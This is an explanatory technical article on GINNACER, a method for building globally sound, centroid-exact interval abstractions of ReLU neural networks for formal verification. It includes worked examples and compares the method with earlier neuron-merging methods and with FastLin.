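# GINNACER: global neural network abstractions that are exact near a chosen input

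## The problem: simplifying a neural network without losing guarantees

GINNACER (Global Interval Neural Network Abstractions with Center-Exact Reconstruction) replaces a trained neural network with a simpler one whose errors have known limits. For any input, the simpler network returns a lower and an upper bound on the original network's output. At one input chosen by the user, both bounds equal the original output. *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro, 2022) introduced the method for feedforward networks with ReLU activations, a common and fairly simple kind of neural network. One of its main intended uses is formal verification, proving that a network behaves acceptably on every input in some range and not only on the inputs tested.

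### ReLU networks and the cost of verifying them

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, then adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a number z. It then applies an activation function to z. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns its input x into max(Wx + b, 0), entry by entry. The final layer usually omits the ReLU.

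*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) uses an example small enough to work out by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The hidden neurons compute max(10x, 0) and max(x, 0), and the output is three times the first value plus four times the second. For x = 20, the hidden values are 200 and 20, so the output is 600 + 80 = 680.

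Verifying a network means either proving that it has some property for every input in a stated region or finding a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, states the basic question as whether a network f satisfies f(x) ≤ τ for every input x in a box X, where τ is a given threshold. Testing can disprove this by finding a single counterexample, but testing alone cannot prove it because the box contains infinitely many inputs. Many properties that involve several outputs reduce to this question once the user adds a few neurons. A well-known application is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of these networks, for instance that they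 always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If each neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming can answer the question quickly. Otherwise, a verifier may have to try both cases for each neuron, which gives up to 2^n combinations for n ReLUs. For one ACAS Xu network that is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, but found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice.

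Verifiers first compute a range for each z over the input region. A neuron is always active if its whole range is positive, and always inactive if none of it is. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls a neuron "unstable" if it could be either, and only unstable neurons add to the verifier's work. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are active for every x between 20 and 21, so the network equals 34x on that interval and its largest output is 714. If the interval runs from −1 to 21 instead, both neurons become unstable. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shows that the worst case grows as 2^U with U unstable neurons, so removing ten of them divides the worst-case search by about a thousand. Because the search can grow so large, verifiers usually run with a time limit and may stop without an answer, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

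Soltanalian proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network, even after small random noise is added to every weight and bias. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on weights that happen to line up in an awkward way. The theorem concerns worst-case networks and leaves open how hard typical trained ones are. One possible way around the difficulty is to reduce the number of ReLUs before verification starts.

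### Compression and abstraction

Engineers have several ways to shrink a network. Pruning deletes weights or neurons that contribute little, distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and quantisation stores the numbers with fewer bits. Each produces a network g that approximates the original f, and engineers usually judge g by how much predictive accuracy it loses. None of these methods guarantees a limit on how much g(x) can differ from f(x) at a particular input.

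This matters for safety because accuracy is an average. In *A Tale of Two Oracles*, a talk on defining and verifying safe AI systems, Manino gave results for a small network trained on the Iris flower dataset. One of its safety properties held with 6-bit numbers, failed with 7-bit numbers and held again with 8-bit numbers. Manino warned that a network's behaviour may change even when its accuracy does not drop. A property proved for the compressed network may therefore not hold for the original, and vice versa.

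Lossless compression methods avoid this problem. They replace or remove neurons that are active for all possible inputs, or inactive for all of them, without changing the network's output for any input, but only a minority of neurons qualify.

Abstraction takes a middle course. It permits error but keeps track of it, by returning a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. In the definition that Manino and colleagues use, a function g that returns an interval for each output is an interval abstraction of f if

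f(x) ∈ g(x) for every x in D,

where D is the domain of validity, the set of inputs for which the bounds hold. An abstraction with this property is sound: on D, the true output never falls outside the bounds. The gap between the upper and the lower bound at a given input is the over-approximation margin.

Soundness lets a safety proof for the abstraction carry over to the original network. Suppose a verifier proves that the upper bound stays at or below τ for every x in X, where X lies inside D. The original output never exceeds the upper bound, so it also stays at or below τ. The converse does not hold, because the upper bound can exceed τ at an input where the original output does not. Such an input is a spurious counterexample, and a verifier will find more of them as the margin between the upper bound and the original output widens.

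Abstractions can be local or global, depending on the choice of D. A local abstraction is valid only in a small region, typically all inputs whose coordinates lie within some distance ε of a chosen point c. A global abstraction is valid for every possible input, so D is the whole input space. Most leading verifiers use local abstractions (FastLin is an early example), because each neuron varies less over a small region and the bounds can be tight. But these abstractions are mainly meant to turn the network into constraints that a solver can handle, and they do not necessarily produce a smaller network. Their bounds also do not apply outside the region, so the user has to compute new ones for inputs there. A global abstraction needs computing only once, and it can itself be a network with fewer ReLUs. However, it also has to hold for inputs very far from any that the user cares about, which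 earlier methods had difficulty with.

### Two earlier ways of merging neurons

Both global methods that preceded GINNACER reduce a network by merging neurons in the same layer, but they differ in how they keep the result sound.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020; first presented at NeurIPS 2019) replaces each weight in the smaller network with an interval, a range from a lowest to a highest value. When several neurons merge into one, the interval on a connection must cover all the weights it replaces. It must also be multiplied by the number of neurons merged at the sending end, because one neuron now stands in for several whose contributions should add up. Without this factor, the merged network in one of the paper's examples returns 1 where the original returns 2. If two neurons merge in each of two successive layers, and the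 four weights between them are 7, 10, 8 and 11, the new weight is 2 × [7, 11] = [14, 22]. The merged neuron in effect carries the average of the old values, and the factor of two makes up for the missing neuron.

The output range of the interval network provably always contains that of the original. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) later pointed out that the proof is specific to ReLU and to intervals, and does not automatically extend to other activation functions. In tests on an ACAS Xu network, the solver never finished on the full network but did finish on merged versions. Merging reduced precision, and the upper bound was loosest for the smallest networks. At the coarsest setting, the choice of which neurons to merge changed the bound by a factor of two.

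Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, avoid interval weights, so the abstract network is an ordinary one that existing verifiers can process directly. They look for an upper bound on the output of a single-output network. Merging neurons carelessly could lower this output, since increasing one neuron's value may raise the output while increasing its neighbour's value lowers it. The method therefore first splits each hidden neuron into copies, according to whether the outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether increasing the neuron's value raises or lowers the final output. This produces four types of neuron and at most quadruples the number of neurons, without changing the output.

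Neurons of the same type can then be merged without reducing the network's output, provided that the inputs to the layer are not negative. On each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the maximum of the old weights if a higher neuron value raises the output, and the minimum if it lowers the output. The outgoing weights are added together. Repeated merging can leave as few as four neurons in each hidden layer.

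Networks that small were too crude for many purposes. In the completed ACAS Xu runs that started from maximal merging, the final network had 268.8 nodes on average, compared with 310 in the original. This 13% reduction is useful when the computation required grows exponentially with network size. But maximal merging leaves at most 24 hidden neurons in a network with six hidden layers, so the procedure had to add back more than 200 neurons on average before it reached an answer.

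The two-neuron network from Cohen and colleagues shows why. Its hidden neurons are of the same type, with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. The merged neuron has incoming weight max(10, 1) = 10 and outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7, so for positive x the output is 70x instead of 34x. At x = 20, the upper bound is 1400, while the true output is 680. The whole error of 720 comes from the second neuron, whose value is counted as 200 instead of 20 and then multiplied by its outgoing weight of 4. Suppose we want to verify that the output never exceeds 800 for inputs between 20 and 21. This property holds, since the true maximum is 714, but a verifier working on the merged network would report x = 20 as a violation.

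Interval weights do not help here. Under Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's rule, the same merge gives an incoming weight of [1, 10] and an outgoing weight of 2 × [3, 4] = [6, 8]. At x = 20, the output interval is [120, 1600].

Having more than one input adds further slack, because the maximum is taken separately for each connection. For example, two neurons with incoming weights (3, −2) and (−1, 4) merge into one with weights (3, 4). For the input (1, 1), the original neurons have the values 1 and 3, but the merged one has the value 7. In a deep network, the next layer receives these inflated values and takes maxima of its own, so the excess can grow from layer to layer. Manino's summary of the two methods was that "error bounds are huge".

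### What GINNACER requires

GINNACER was a response to these wide bounds. Edoardo Manino, the corresponding author, was a postdoctoral researcher in neural network verification at the University of Manchester. His co-authors were Iury Bessa, at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil, and Lucas Cordeiro, also at Manchester. The preprint dates from October 2022. The journal *Neural Networks* published the final version, *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (2023), online on 7 June 2023 and in its August issue. The work was funded by EnnCore, a project that Cordeiro led as principal investigator from February 2021 to December 2025 with about £1.7 million from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. UKRI's *EnnCore* record describes a broad programme for safeguarding neural systems, with scalable verification among its goals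 and case studies in cancer diagnosis and energy demand. EnnCore's open-source outputs include the code and data for GINNACER.

Manino describes the plan as a kind of pruning with certified error bounds: make the network smaller, verify the smaller one, and transfer the result to the original. For this to work on large networks, the bounds have to be valid everywhere and still tight enough to prove something. Manino and colleagues turn the aim into three requirements on an abstraction g of a network f:

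1. Global soundness: f(x) lies in g(x) for every possible input x.
2. Reduced non-linearity: g is itself a neural network, with no more ReLUs than f.
3. Centre-exact reconstruction: there is an input c, the centroid, at which g(c) contains only f(c).

Only the third is new. Earlier methods showed that bounds can satisfy the other two and still be too wide to be useful. Centre-exactness makes the margin zero at least at the centroid. Since both bounds are continuous, the margin must also be small sufficiently close to the centroid, but the definition doesn't limit how fast it grows from there.

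The definition is permissive enough that the original network meets all three requirements if its output is written twice, as both lower and upper bound, although this removes no ReLUs. An algorithm's practical value depends on how many ReLUs it can remove and how wide the bounds become away from the centroid, and removing more ReLUs tends to widen the bounds. Merging by maxima, as Elboher and colleagues do it, would not meet the definition in the two-neuron example if the centroid were x = 20, because the upper bound there is 1400 instead of 680. GINNACER also merges by maxima, but it first rewrites each layer so that every ReLU is inactive at the centroid, then rejects any merge that would make the shared ReLU active there.

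## How GINNACER builds its bounds, layer by layer

GINNACER starts from a trained network and a centroid, and works through the layers from input to output. For every neuron, it builds two formulas, a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's output. The bounds from each layer serve as the inputs to the next. In the formulas below, σ is the ReLU. For a given layer, x is the list of numbers entering it, W and b are its weights and biases, and c is the value of x when the network's input is the centroid.

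A layer with two inputs and three neurons is enough to show most of the steps. Suppose that c = (1, 1) and that the neurons compute these values before applying the ReLU:

- neuron 1: x₁ − 3x₂
- neuron 2: x₁ + 3x₂ − 1
- neuron 3: −2x₁ + x₂

At the centroid the values are −2, 3 and −1. Only neuron 2 is active, and the layer's outputs are 0, 3 and 0.

### Making the inputs non-negative

The merging step works only if all of the layer's inputs are non-negative. This holds for every layer after the first, because its inputs are ReLU outputs. The network's own inputs may be negative, so Manino and colleagues add an optional pre-layer based on the identity x = σ(x) − σ(−x). It splits each input into a positive part σ(x) and a negative part σ(−x), so 3 becomes (3, 0) and −3 becomes (0, 3). The first layer then applies its weights W to the positive parts and −W to the negative parts, which leaves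 its output unchanged for every input.

The pre-layer adds two ReLUs per input. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so it gains ten ReLUs on top of its 300. A colour image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 inputs and would need 55,296 extra ReLUs. Manino and colleagues prove that the abstraction never has more ReLUs than the original, but their count excludes the pre-layer. The extra ReLUs add work for a verifier only where an input can take both signs within the region of interest, because elsewhere each one is always active or always inactive.

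The user can avoid the pre-layer in two ways. They can leave the first layer unchanged and abstract from the second layer onward. Or, if the inputs have a known lower limit, they can rescale the inputs so that they are never negative. The bounds then hold only for inputs above that limit, which is enough if no others can occur.

### The inactive canonical form

The next step makes every ReLU inactive at the centroid, using the identity σ(z) = σ(−z) + z. For z = 5 the right-hand side is 0 + 5 = 5, and for z = −2 it is 2 − 2 = 0. We can therefore replace a neuron that is active at the centroid with one that has the negated input, which is inactive there, plus the linear term z.

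To write this for a whole layer, let A be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose value at the centroid is zero or more, and a 0 for each of the others. Let S = I − 2A, which has −1 and 1 in the same places. Then define

r = S(Wx + b) and t = A(Wx + b).

The layer's output is σ(r) + t, which is its inactive canonical form. For the example, this gives:

| Neuron | r | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − 3x₂ | 0 |
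| 2 | −x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 |
| 3 | −2x₁ + x₂ | 0 |

The rewritten layer still gives the same output as the original for every x. The linear term t is what the neuron would output if it stayed in the state it has at the centroid. GINNACER approximates only the correction σ(r), which is zero until the neuron switches state and then grows with the distance past the switching point.

### Bounding the corrections

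For the lower bound, GINNACER drops the correction. Since σ(r) is never negative, the output is at least t. This bound requires no ReLUs.

The upper bound has to keep some ReLUs, but several neurons can share one. For a group D of neurons, GINNACER takes the largest weight on each input and the largest bias:

V_j = the maximum of (SW)_ij over all neurons i in D, and u = the maximum of (Sb)_i over the same neurons.

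GINNACER then computes the shared value R = V·x + u. Because no input is negative, R is at least as large as every r in the group. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so σ(R) is at least as large as every correction. Neuron i's output is therefore at most σ(R) + t_i.

Neurons 1 and 2 have weights 1 and −1 on x₁, −3 and −3 on x₂, and biases 0 and 1, so their shared value is R = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Without the condition on the inputs, R would not be a bound, because at x = (−2, 0), R is −1 while r for neuron 2 is 3.

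Manino and colleagues point out that both earlier global methods take essentially the same maxima, but those methods replace the neurons themselves. In GINNACER, the neurons share only the correction, and each keeps its own linear term. Neurons 1 and 2 can therefore share a ReLU even though their outputs at the centroid are 0 and 3. The layer still returns one interval per neuron and needs a full set of weights for the linear terms, so GINNACER reduces the number of ReLUs but not the number of neurons or the arithmetic.

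### Choosing which neurons share a ReLU

A group may share a ReLU only if it is a valid subset, meaning that R is zero or negative at the centroid (V·c + u ≤ 0). A single neuron is always a valid subset because the canonical form has already made it inactive at the centroid.

For neurons 1 and 2, R = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 at the centroid, so they can merge. Adding neuron 3 changes the shared value to x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is 3 at the centroid, so the three can't merge. Neuron 3 also can't merge with either of the others alone, so it keeps its own ReLU, and the layer goes from three ReLUs to two.

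The paper's Algorithm 3 begins with every neuron in its own group. It tries to merge each later group into the first, one at a time, and keeps every merge that passes the test. It then does the same with the next surviving group, and so on. A single pass is enough because adding neurons can only raise the maxima, so a merge that fails once would also fail after the groups have grown.

However, the algorithm accepts the first merge that passes. A neuron that could join either of two groups joins the one the algorithm checks first, even if the other has more similar weights and would give a tighter bound. Elboher and colleagues compare all eligible pairs before each merge and choose the pair whose incoming weights differ least. Manino and colleagues considered this too slow for wide layers, and they considered it infeasible to find the best possible partition.

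For a layer with n neurons and m inputs, Algorithm 3 tries between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 merges. Each takes time proportional to m, so the total time is of order n²m. This step takes longer than any other part of building the abstraction, but it happens only once per centroid. Evaluating the finished layer, like evaluating the original one, takes time of order nm, although it involves three linear maps instead of one.

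Here are the true outputs and the resulting bounds at several inputs:

| Input | True outputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the centroid | 0, 3, 0 | [0, 0] | [3, 3] | [0, 0] |
| (2, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | [0, 3] | [1, 4] | [0, 0] |
| (0, 1) | 0, 2, 1 | [0, 0] | [2, 2] | [0, 1] |
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 0] |

At (2, 0), the shared value R is 3, while the corrections needed for neurons 1 and 2 are only 2 and 0. At (0, 1), neuron 3 has switched on and outputs 1, but its lower bound is still 0. Neuron 3 doesn't share its ReLU with any other neuron, so this slack comes entirely from dropping the correction in the lower bound. Even a GINNACER abstraction that merges no neurons is therefore looser than the original network.

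### Carrying the bounds to the next layer

After the first layer, each layer's inputs are intervals, with lower bounds listed in l and upper bounds in h. To bound a product Mx, GINNACER splits the matrix M into its positive entries M⁺ and negative entries M⁻. The largest possible value is M⁺h + M⁻l and the smallest is M⁺l + M⁻h. GINNACER uses this interval rule to find the largest R for each group and the largest and smallest t for each neuron. The new lower bound is the smallest t, and the new upper bound is σ(largest R) plus the largest t. A final layer without ReLUs needs only the interval rule.

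This rule is standard interval arithmetic. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes it as a way to bound a network over a box of inputs. When GINNACER evaluates a single input, the intervals start with zero width, so any width they gain comes from the approximated corrections. Interval arithmetic then tends to amplify that width.

If the next layer subtracts neuron 2's output from neuron 1's, the true difference at (2, 0) is 2 − 1 = 1. The outputs' intervals are [0, 3] and [1, 4], so interval subtraction gives [0 − 4, 3 − 1] = [−4, 2], which has width 6, although each original interval has width 3. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as if they varied independently, but both depend on the same x. In the simplest case of this problem, given in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), x lies in [0, 1]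 and interval subtraction puts x − x in [−1, 1], although it is always 0.

The bounds on the new neuron's output depend on whether the neuron is active at the centroid. Its value there is 0 − 3 = −3, so it is inactive, and at (2, 0) GINNACER bounds its output by [0, 2]. The true output is 1. Suppose another neuron computes the opposite difference, neuron 2's output minus neuron 1's. It is active at the centroid, its value at (2, 0) lies in [−2, 4], and its true output is 0. GINNACER's lower bound is −2. Its upper bound is σ(2) + 4 = 6, because GINNACER maximises the correction and the linear term separately, even though one is large only when the other is small. Plain interval arithmetic would give [0, 4] from the same incoming intervals, so GINNACER's bounds in deeper layers can be looser than those of a much simpler method.

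A ReLU's output is never negative, so raising negative lower bounds to zero would remove part of this slack. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* uses this fact to tighten its bounds, but GINNACER does not raise negative lower bounds to zero. Doing so would take very little computation when evaluating the bounds at a given input. But replacing t with max(t, 0) amounts to adding a ReLU, and a verifier would have to handle each one.

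### Why the bounds are sound, and exact at the centroid

The proof of soundness goes one layer at a time. Suppose the true values entering a layer lie within their intervals. Dropping a correction can only lower a neuron's output, and replacing the correction with σ(R) can only raise the output. The interval rule then takes the worst case of each term, so the true output stays within the new bounds. Since the first layer receives the exact input, the argument extends to the network's final output, for any input and any grouping of neurons.

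Exactness at the centroid depends on the valid-subset test. If a layer receives exactly c, every R is zero or negative, so every shared ReLU returns 0 and both bounds equal t, which at c is also the original layer's output. GINNACER uses this output, (0, 3, 0) in the example, as the centroid of the next layer and builds that layer's canonical form and groups around it. Each layer therefore receives the point at which its own bounds coincide, and the margin stays at zero through to the output. If the next layer were built around any other point, its shared ReLUs could be active at (0, 3, 0), and exactness would be lost.

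These steps also tighten the bounds for the earlier two-neuron network, 3σ(10x) + 4σ(x), where direct merging gave an upper bound of 1400 at x = 20 although the true output is 680. With x = 20 as the centroid, both neurons are active, so their r values are −10x and −x. The two neurons can share a ReLU, which is inactive for every positive x. The upper and lower bounds then both equal 34x for all positive x, and a verifier can prove that the output stays below 800 for inputs between 20 and 21.

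The bounds are loose for negative x. At x = −1, the true output is 0, but the bounds are −34 and 36. Because x can be negative, the abstraction also needs the pre-layer, so it has three ReLUs in total, while the original network has two.

### How far the exact region extends

Formally, the bounds only have to coincide at the centroid, but the construction usually makes them coincide near it too. If every R is strictly negative at the centroid, then by continuity every R stays negative in some neighbourhood, and the bounds coincide throughout it.

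Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, define an activation region as the set of inputs that make the same neurons active. Within each region, the network is affine (a linear function plus a constant). For a single layer with exact inputs, all of GINNACER's bounds are exact if and only if every R is zero or negative. Every r in a group is at most R, so at these inputs no neuron has switched on or off relative to the centroid. These inputs therefore lie inside a region where the original layer is affine.

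The region where the bounds are exact can be much smaller than the region where the layer follows the same affine function as at the centroid, because R may become positive before any neuron switches. In the example, suppose x₁ increases from its value at the centroid while x₂ stays at 1. Neuron 1 remains inactive until x₁ = 3, but the shared value x₁ − 2 becomes positive once x₁ exceeds 2. At (3, 1), the layer still follows the centroid's affine function and neurons 1 and 2 output 0 and 5, but their bounds are [0, 1] and [5, 6].

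The bounds for a whole network are exact wherever the shared ReLUs in every layer are inactive. They can occasionally be exact elsewhere, because a later neuron may stay inactive across its entire incoming interval and so remove the looseness in that interval. Holding every neuron of the original network f in its centroid state gives an affine function L. This is the same as setting every correction to zero, which GINNACER's bounds always allow for. The interval at any input x therefore contains both L(x) and f(x), so it is at least as wide as the distance between them.

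The bounds can therefore coincide only where f(x) = L(x). Away from the centroid, the margin must be at least the difference between f(x) and L(x), however well the algorithm chooses its groups. Neuron 3 reaches this minimum at (0, 1), where L gives 0, the true output is 1, and the margin is 1. Reducing the margin further would require a different centroid or a lower bound that keeps some of the ReLUs.

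### Which networks the construction covers

The algorithm applies to fully connected layers with ReLUs. Image-recognition networks often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer and many neurons share the same weights. Manino and colleagues unroll these into fully connected layers whose weights are mostly zero. In March 2023, they released a Python library that computes the abstraction.

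Other activation functions would need a new derivation, which Manino and colleagues think is possible but leave to future work. The correction can vanish throughout a neighbourhood of the centroid because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. The hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function, has no straight piece, so no linear term could match it over a whole neighbourhood.

It also produces negative outputs, which would break the condition that merging depends on. *Abstract Neural Networks* proves that merging with interval weights can become unsound when an activation function takes both signs. Its remedy is to add a constant that makes all the outputs non-negative. This requires at most one extra neuron per layer. For the hyperbolic tangent, a constant of 1 is always enough because the output never falls below −1. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead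 of setting them to zero, has no lower limit, so the remedy works only within a bounded region of inputs.

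## How tight and how fast it is, against global and local methods

In 2022 and 2023, Manino and colleagues compared GINNACER with the two earlier global methods and with FastLin, a local method. FastLin was designed for robustness certification, which means finding how far an input can move before a classifier assigns it to a different class.

### How FastLin bounds a network inside a box

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) look for a distance ε around a given image within which the predicted class cannot change. Their method, FastLin, does this by bounding the network's outputs over the box of inputs within ε of the image in every coordinate.

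FastLin first computes a range [l, u] for each neuron's value z over the box. If the range doesn't cross zero, FastLin represents the neuron exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU may switch, and FastLin encloses it between two parallel lines:

dz ≤ σ(z) ≤ d(z − l), where d = u/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The gap between them is −dl at every z.

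FastLin substitutes one layer's lines into the next until it has two linear functions of the network's input, one above the output and one below. These functions also have the same slope, so the margin is the same at every point in the box. FastLin calculates the first layer's ranges directly from the box, and each later layer's ranges from the linear bounds on the layer before it.

The three-neuron layer used earlier to explain GINNACER shows how the two methods differ. Its first two neurons have the values x₁ − 3x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 before the ReLU, and the centroid is (1, 1). Suppose the network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. In the box with ε = 1, the two values range over [−6, 2] and [−1, 7], so both ReLUs may switch. FastLin's slopes are 1/4 and 7/8, its gaps are 1.5 and 0.875, and its margin on the output is 2.375 everywhere in the box.

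GINNACER's margin on the same output is 2σ(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), which depends on the input. It is zero at the centroid and on two-thirds of the box, but rises to 6 at the corner (2, 0). GINNACER is tighter than FastLin on about 86% of the box, although its largest margin is more than twice as wide. For smaller boxes, the comparison is as follows:

| ε | FastLin's margin | GINNACER's largest margin in the box |
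|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.375 | 6 |

At ε = 0.5, neither neuron can switch inside the box, so FastLin is exact. GINNACER is looser because the two neurons share a ReLU that becomes active before either of them switches. FastLin can therefore be tighter than GINNACER even close to the centroid.

Another difference can favour GINNACER in a network with many neurons. Its margin at a given input comes only from the shared ReLUs that are active there, whereas FastLin's includes a contribution from every ReLU that could switch anywhere in the box and affect the output, even at inputs where none has switched.

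The user has to recompute FastLin's bounds for each new box, but this is fast. On digit-recognition networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues needed about 1.1 seconds per image, while a method based on linear programming took 53 seconds and certified distances only about 10% larger. FastLin's certified distances were still conservative, averaging 0.022 per pixel, while the smallest changes an attack found to cause a chosen misclassification averaged 0.148. The true limit lies between the two.

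### The networks and the measurements

Manino and colleagues used four kinds of network:

| Network | Task | Layers with ReLUs | Total ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | Aircraft collision avoidance | 6 of 50 neurons | 300 each |
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 6 of 256 neurons | 1,536 |
| ToyADMOS | Detecting anomalies in machine sounds | 8 of 128 neurons and one of 8 | 1,032 |
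| Visual Wake Words | Detecting people in images | 16 of 1,152 to 4,608 neurons | 61,056 |

The ToyADMOS network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a middle layer of eight neurons. The Visual Wake Words network is convolutional, and the experiments cover only its last 16 layers, so the results don't describe the whole network.

The GINNACER paper measures tightness by sampling 10,000 random points on the surface of a cube whose faces lie at distance δ from a chosen centroid, and recording the largest margin at any of these points. The measurement is repeated for other values of δ. This tests the abstractions by themselves, without a verifier or a particular safety property.

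The GINNACER paper compares its method with two global methods, using the same number of ReLUs for each where possible. Neither global method can handle negative inputs, so both used the same pre-layer as GINNACER. In these tests, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's interval networks merged random pairs of neurons within a layer, while Elboher and colleagues' method chose its pairs greedily.

### GINNACER's margins against the others

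In a small example comparing the methods, Manino and colleagues trained a network with one input and two hidden layers of 64 neurons to reproduce a curve, using 201 points between −10 and 10. GINNACER and two older global methods each halved the network's 128 ReLUs, keeping 9 in the first layer and 55 in the second. The older methods gave very wide bounds across the whole range. GINNACER's bounds were also valid everywhere, but they met the original curve around the chosen centre. FastLin, which used no ReLUs, gave tight bounds only in a small interval around x = 2.

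Results were similar on the larger networks. GINNACER's margins were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the two global methods, even far from the centroid. They were roughly level with FastLin's, though tighter near the centroid and looser far from it on Visual Wake Words.

Manino and colleagues attribute GINNACER's advantage over the other global methods to how it aligns its layers, which keeps the margin at the centroid at zero throughout the network. They conclude that this alignment tightens the bounds globally as well as locally. They also acknowledge that the margins are small only close to the centroid, so the bounds may be too loose to be useful farther away, even where they are tighter than those of the other global methods.

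Abstractions with the same number of ReLUs can also differ in complexity. When an older method merges 64 neurons into 9, it passes 9 values or intervals to the next layer, while GINNACER with 9 ReLUs still passes on 64 intervals. Part of its advantage may therefore come from retaining more of the original network. Comparing abstractions with equal numbers of weights would help separate this effect from that of the alignment, but the ReLU count is more relevant if the aim is to make verification easier.

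### What the sampling can miss

The comparison with FastLin depends more on how the margins were measured. FastLin's margin is the same throughout its box, so measuring it at one point gives the exact value. GINNACER's margin varies, so the largest of 10,000 sampled values may be well below the true maximum.

The structure of GINNACER's bounds shows where that maximum lies. If GINNACER abstracts every layer, its upper bound is a convex function of the network's input and its lower bound is concave, because each layer builds its upper bounds from positive multiples of the incoming upper bounds and negative multiples of the incoming lower bounds, then applies a ReLU, which preserves convexity. The margin is therefore also convex. Since the margin is zero at the centroid, it never shrinks along a straight line away from the centroid, and doubling the distance at least doubles the margin.

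The margin is convex, so its maximum over the cube is at a corner. Sampling only the surface is therefore reasonable, but random points on the surface of a cube with hundreds of dimensions are almost never near a corner.

To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose a first-layer neuron has weights of equal size w on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The largest possible change in its value, reached at a corner of the cube, is 784wδ. At a random point, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is about 16wδ. If the points are drawn uniformly from the surface, the largest shift among 10,000 of them is about 62wδ, or 8% of the maximum. For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, the same calculation gives about 90%.

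FastLin's bounds use one margin for the entire cube, so that margin has to allow for the corners. Rough parity on the image and sound networks therefore means that GINNACER does about as well as FastLin at typical points. GINNACER's largest margin in the cube could be much wider. This may not matter for bounding the output at ordinary inputs, but a safety proof for the whole cube has to include the corners. The sampling also understates the margins of the older global methods, so it is less likely to change their ranking against GINNACER.

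The experiment favoured FastLin by recomputing it for each distance, while GINNACER was built once for each centroid and then evaluated at every distance. If a user computed FastLin only once, for the largest box, its margin would be as wide near the centroid as at the edge. In the example above, FastLin's margin at (1, 1) would then be 2.375, where GINNACER's is zero.

The FastLin baseline may have been weaker than the original method. Manino and colleagues describe it as getting its input ranges by propagating intervals through the network, whereas Weng and colleagues compute them from the linear bounds. Plain interval propagation usually gives wider ranges, which make more neurons appear able to switch and widen the gaps between the lines. Manino and colleagues also cite CROWN, a successor to FastLin that chooses its lines to reduce the margin, but did not include it in the comparison.

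The margin comparison used only a few centroids. The number of ReLUs that GINNACER removes varies greatly between centroids, so the margins may vary too. The gap between GINNACER and the older global methods is wide enough that their ranking would probably stay the same with more centroids, but the near-tie with FastLin might not hold.

### How many ReLUs it removes

To measure compression, Manino and colleagues used many more centroids. For the ACAS Xu networks, they used the centres of the input regions in ten safety properties. For MNIST and ToyADMOS, they used 1,000 dataset examples each, and for Visual Wake Words, 1,000 photographs, half containing a person.

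The share of ReLUs removed varied widely between networks, layers and centroids. Manino and colleagues found general trends hard to identify, but suggested that GINNACER removes fewer ReLUs where a layer with many dimensions feeds into one with few. This happens at the end of the ACAS Xu networks, where 50 dimensions become 5, and in the middle of the ToyADMOS network, where 128 become 8. They did not determine whether this limit comes from the networks themselves or from the simple procedure that chooses which neurons to merge.

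GINNACER removed a larger share in the wide layers of Visual Wake Words. Manino and colleagues suggest this is because each convolutional neuron has only a few incoming connections, which gives the weight matrix a low rank and makes merging easier. But a matrix with few non-zero entries need not have a low rank. The identity matrix, for example, has only one non-zero entry per row and has full rank. Another possible reason is that many of a layer's inputs are zero at the centroid, so differences between the neurons' weights on those inputs don't affect the merging test.

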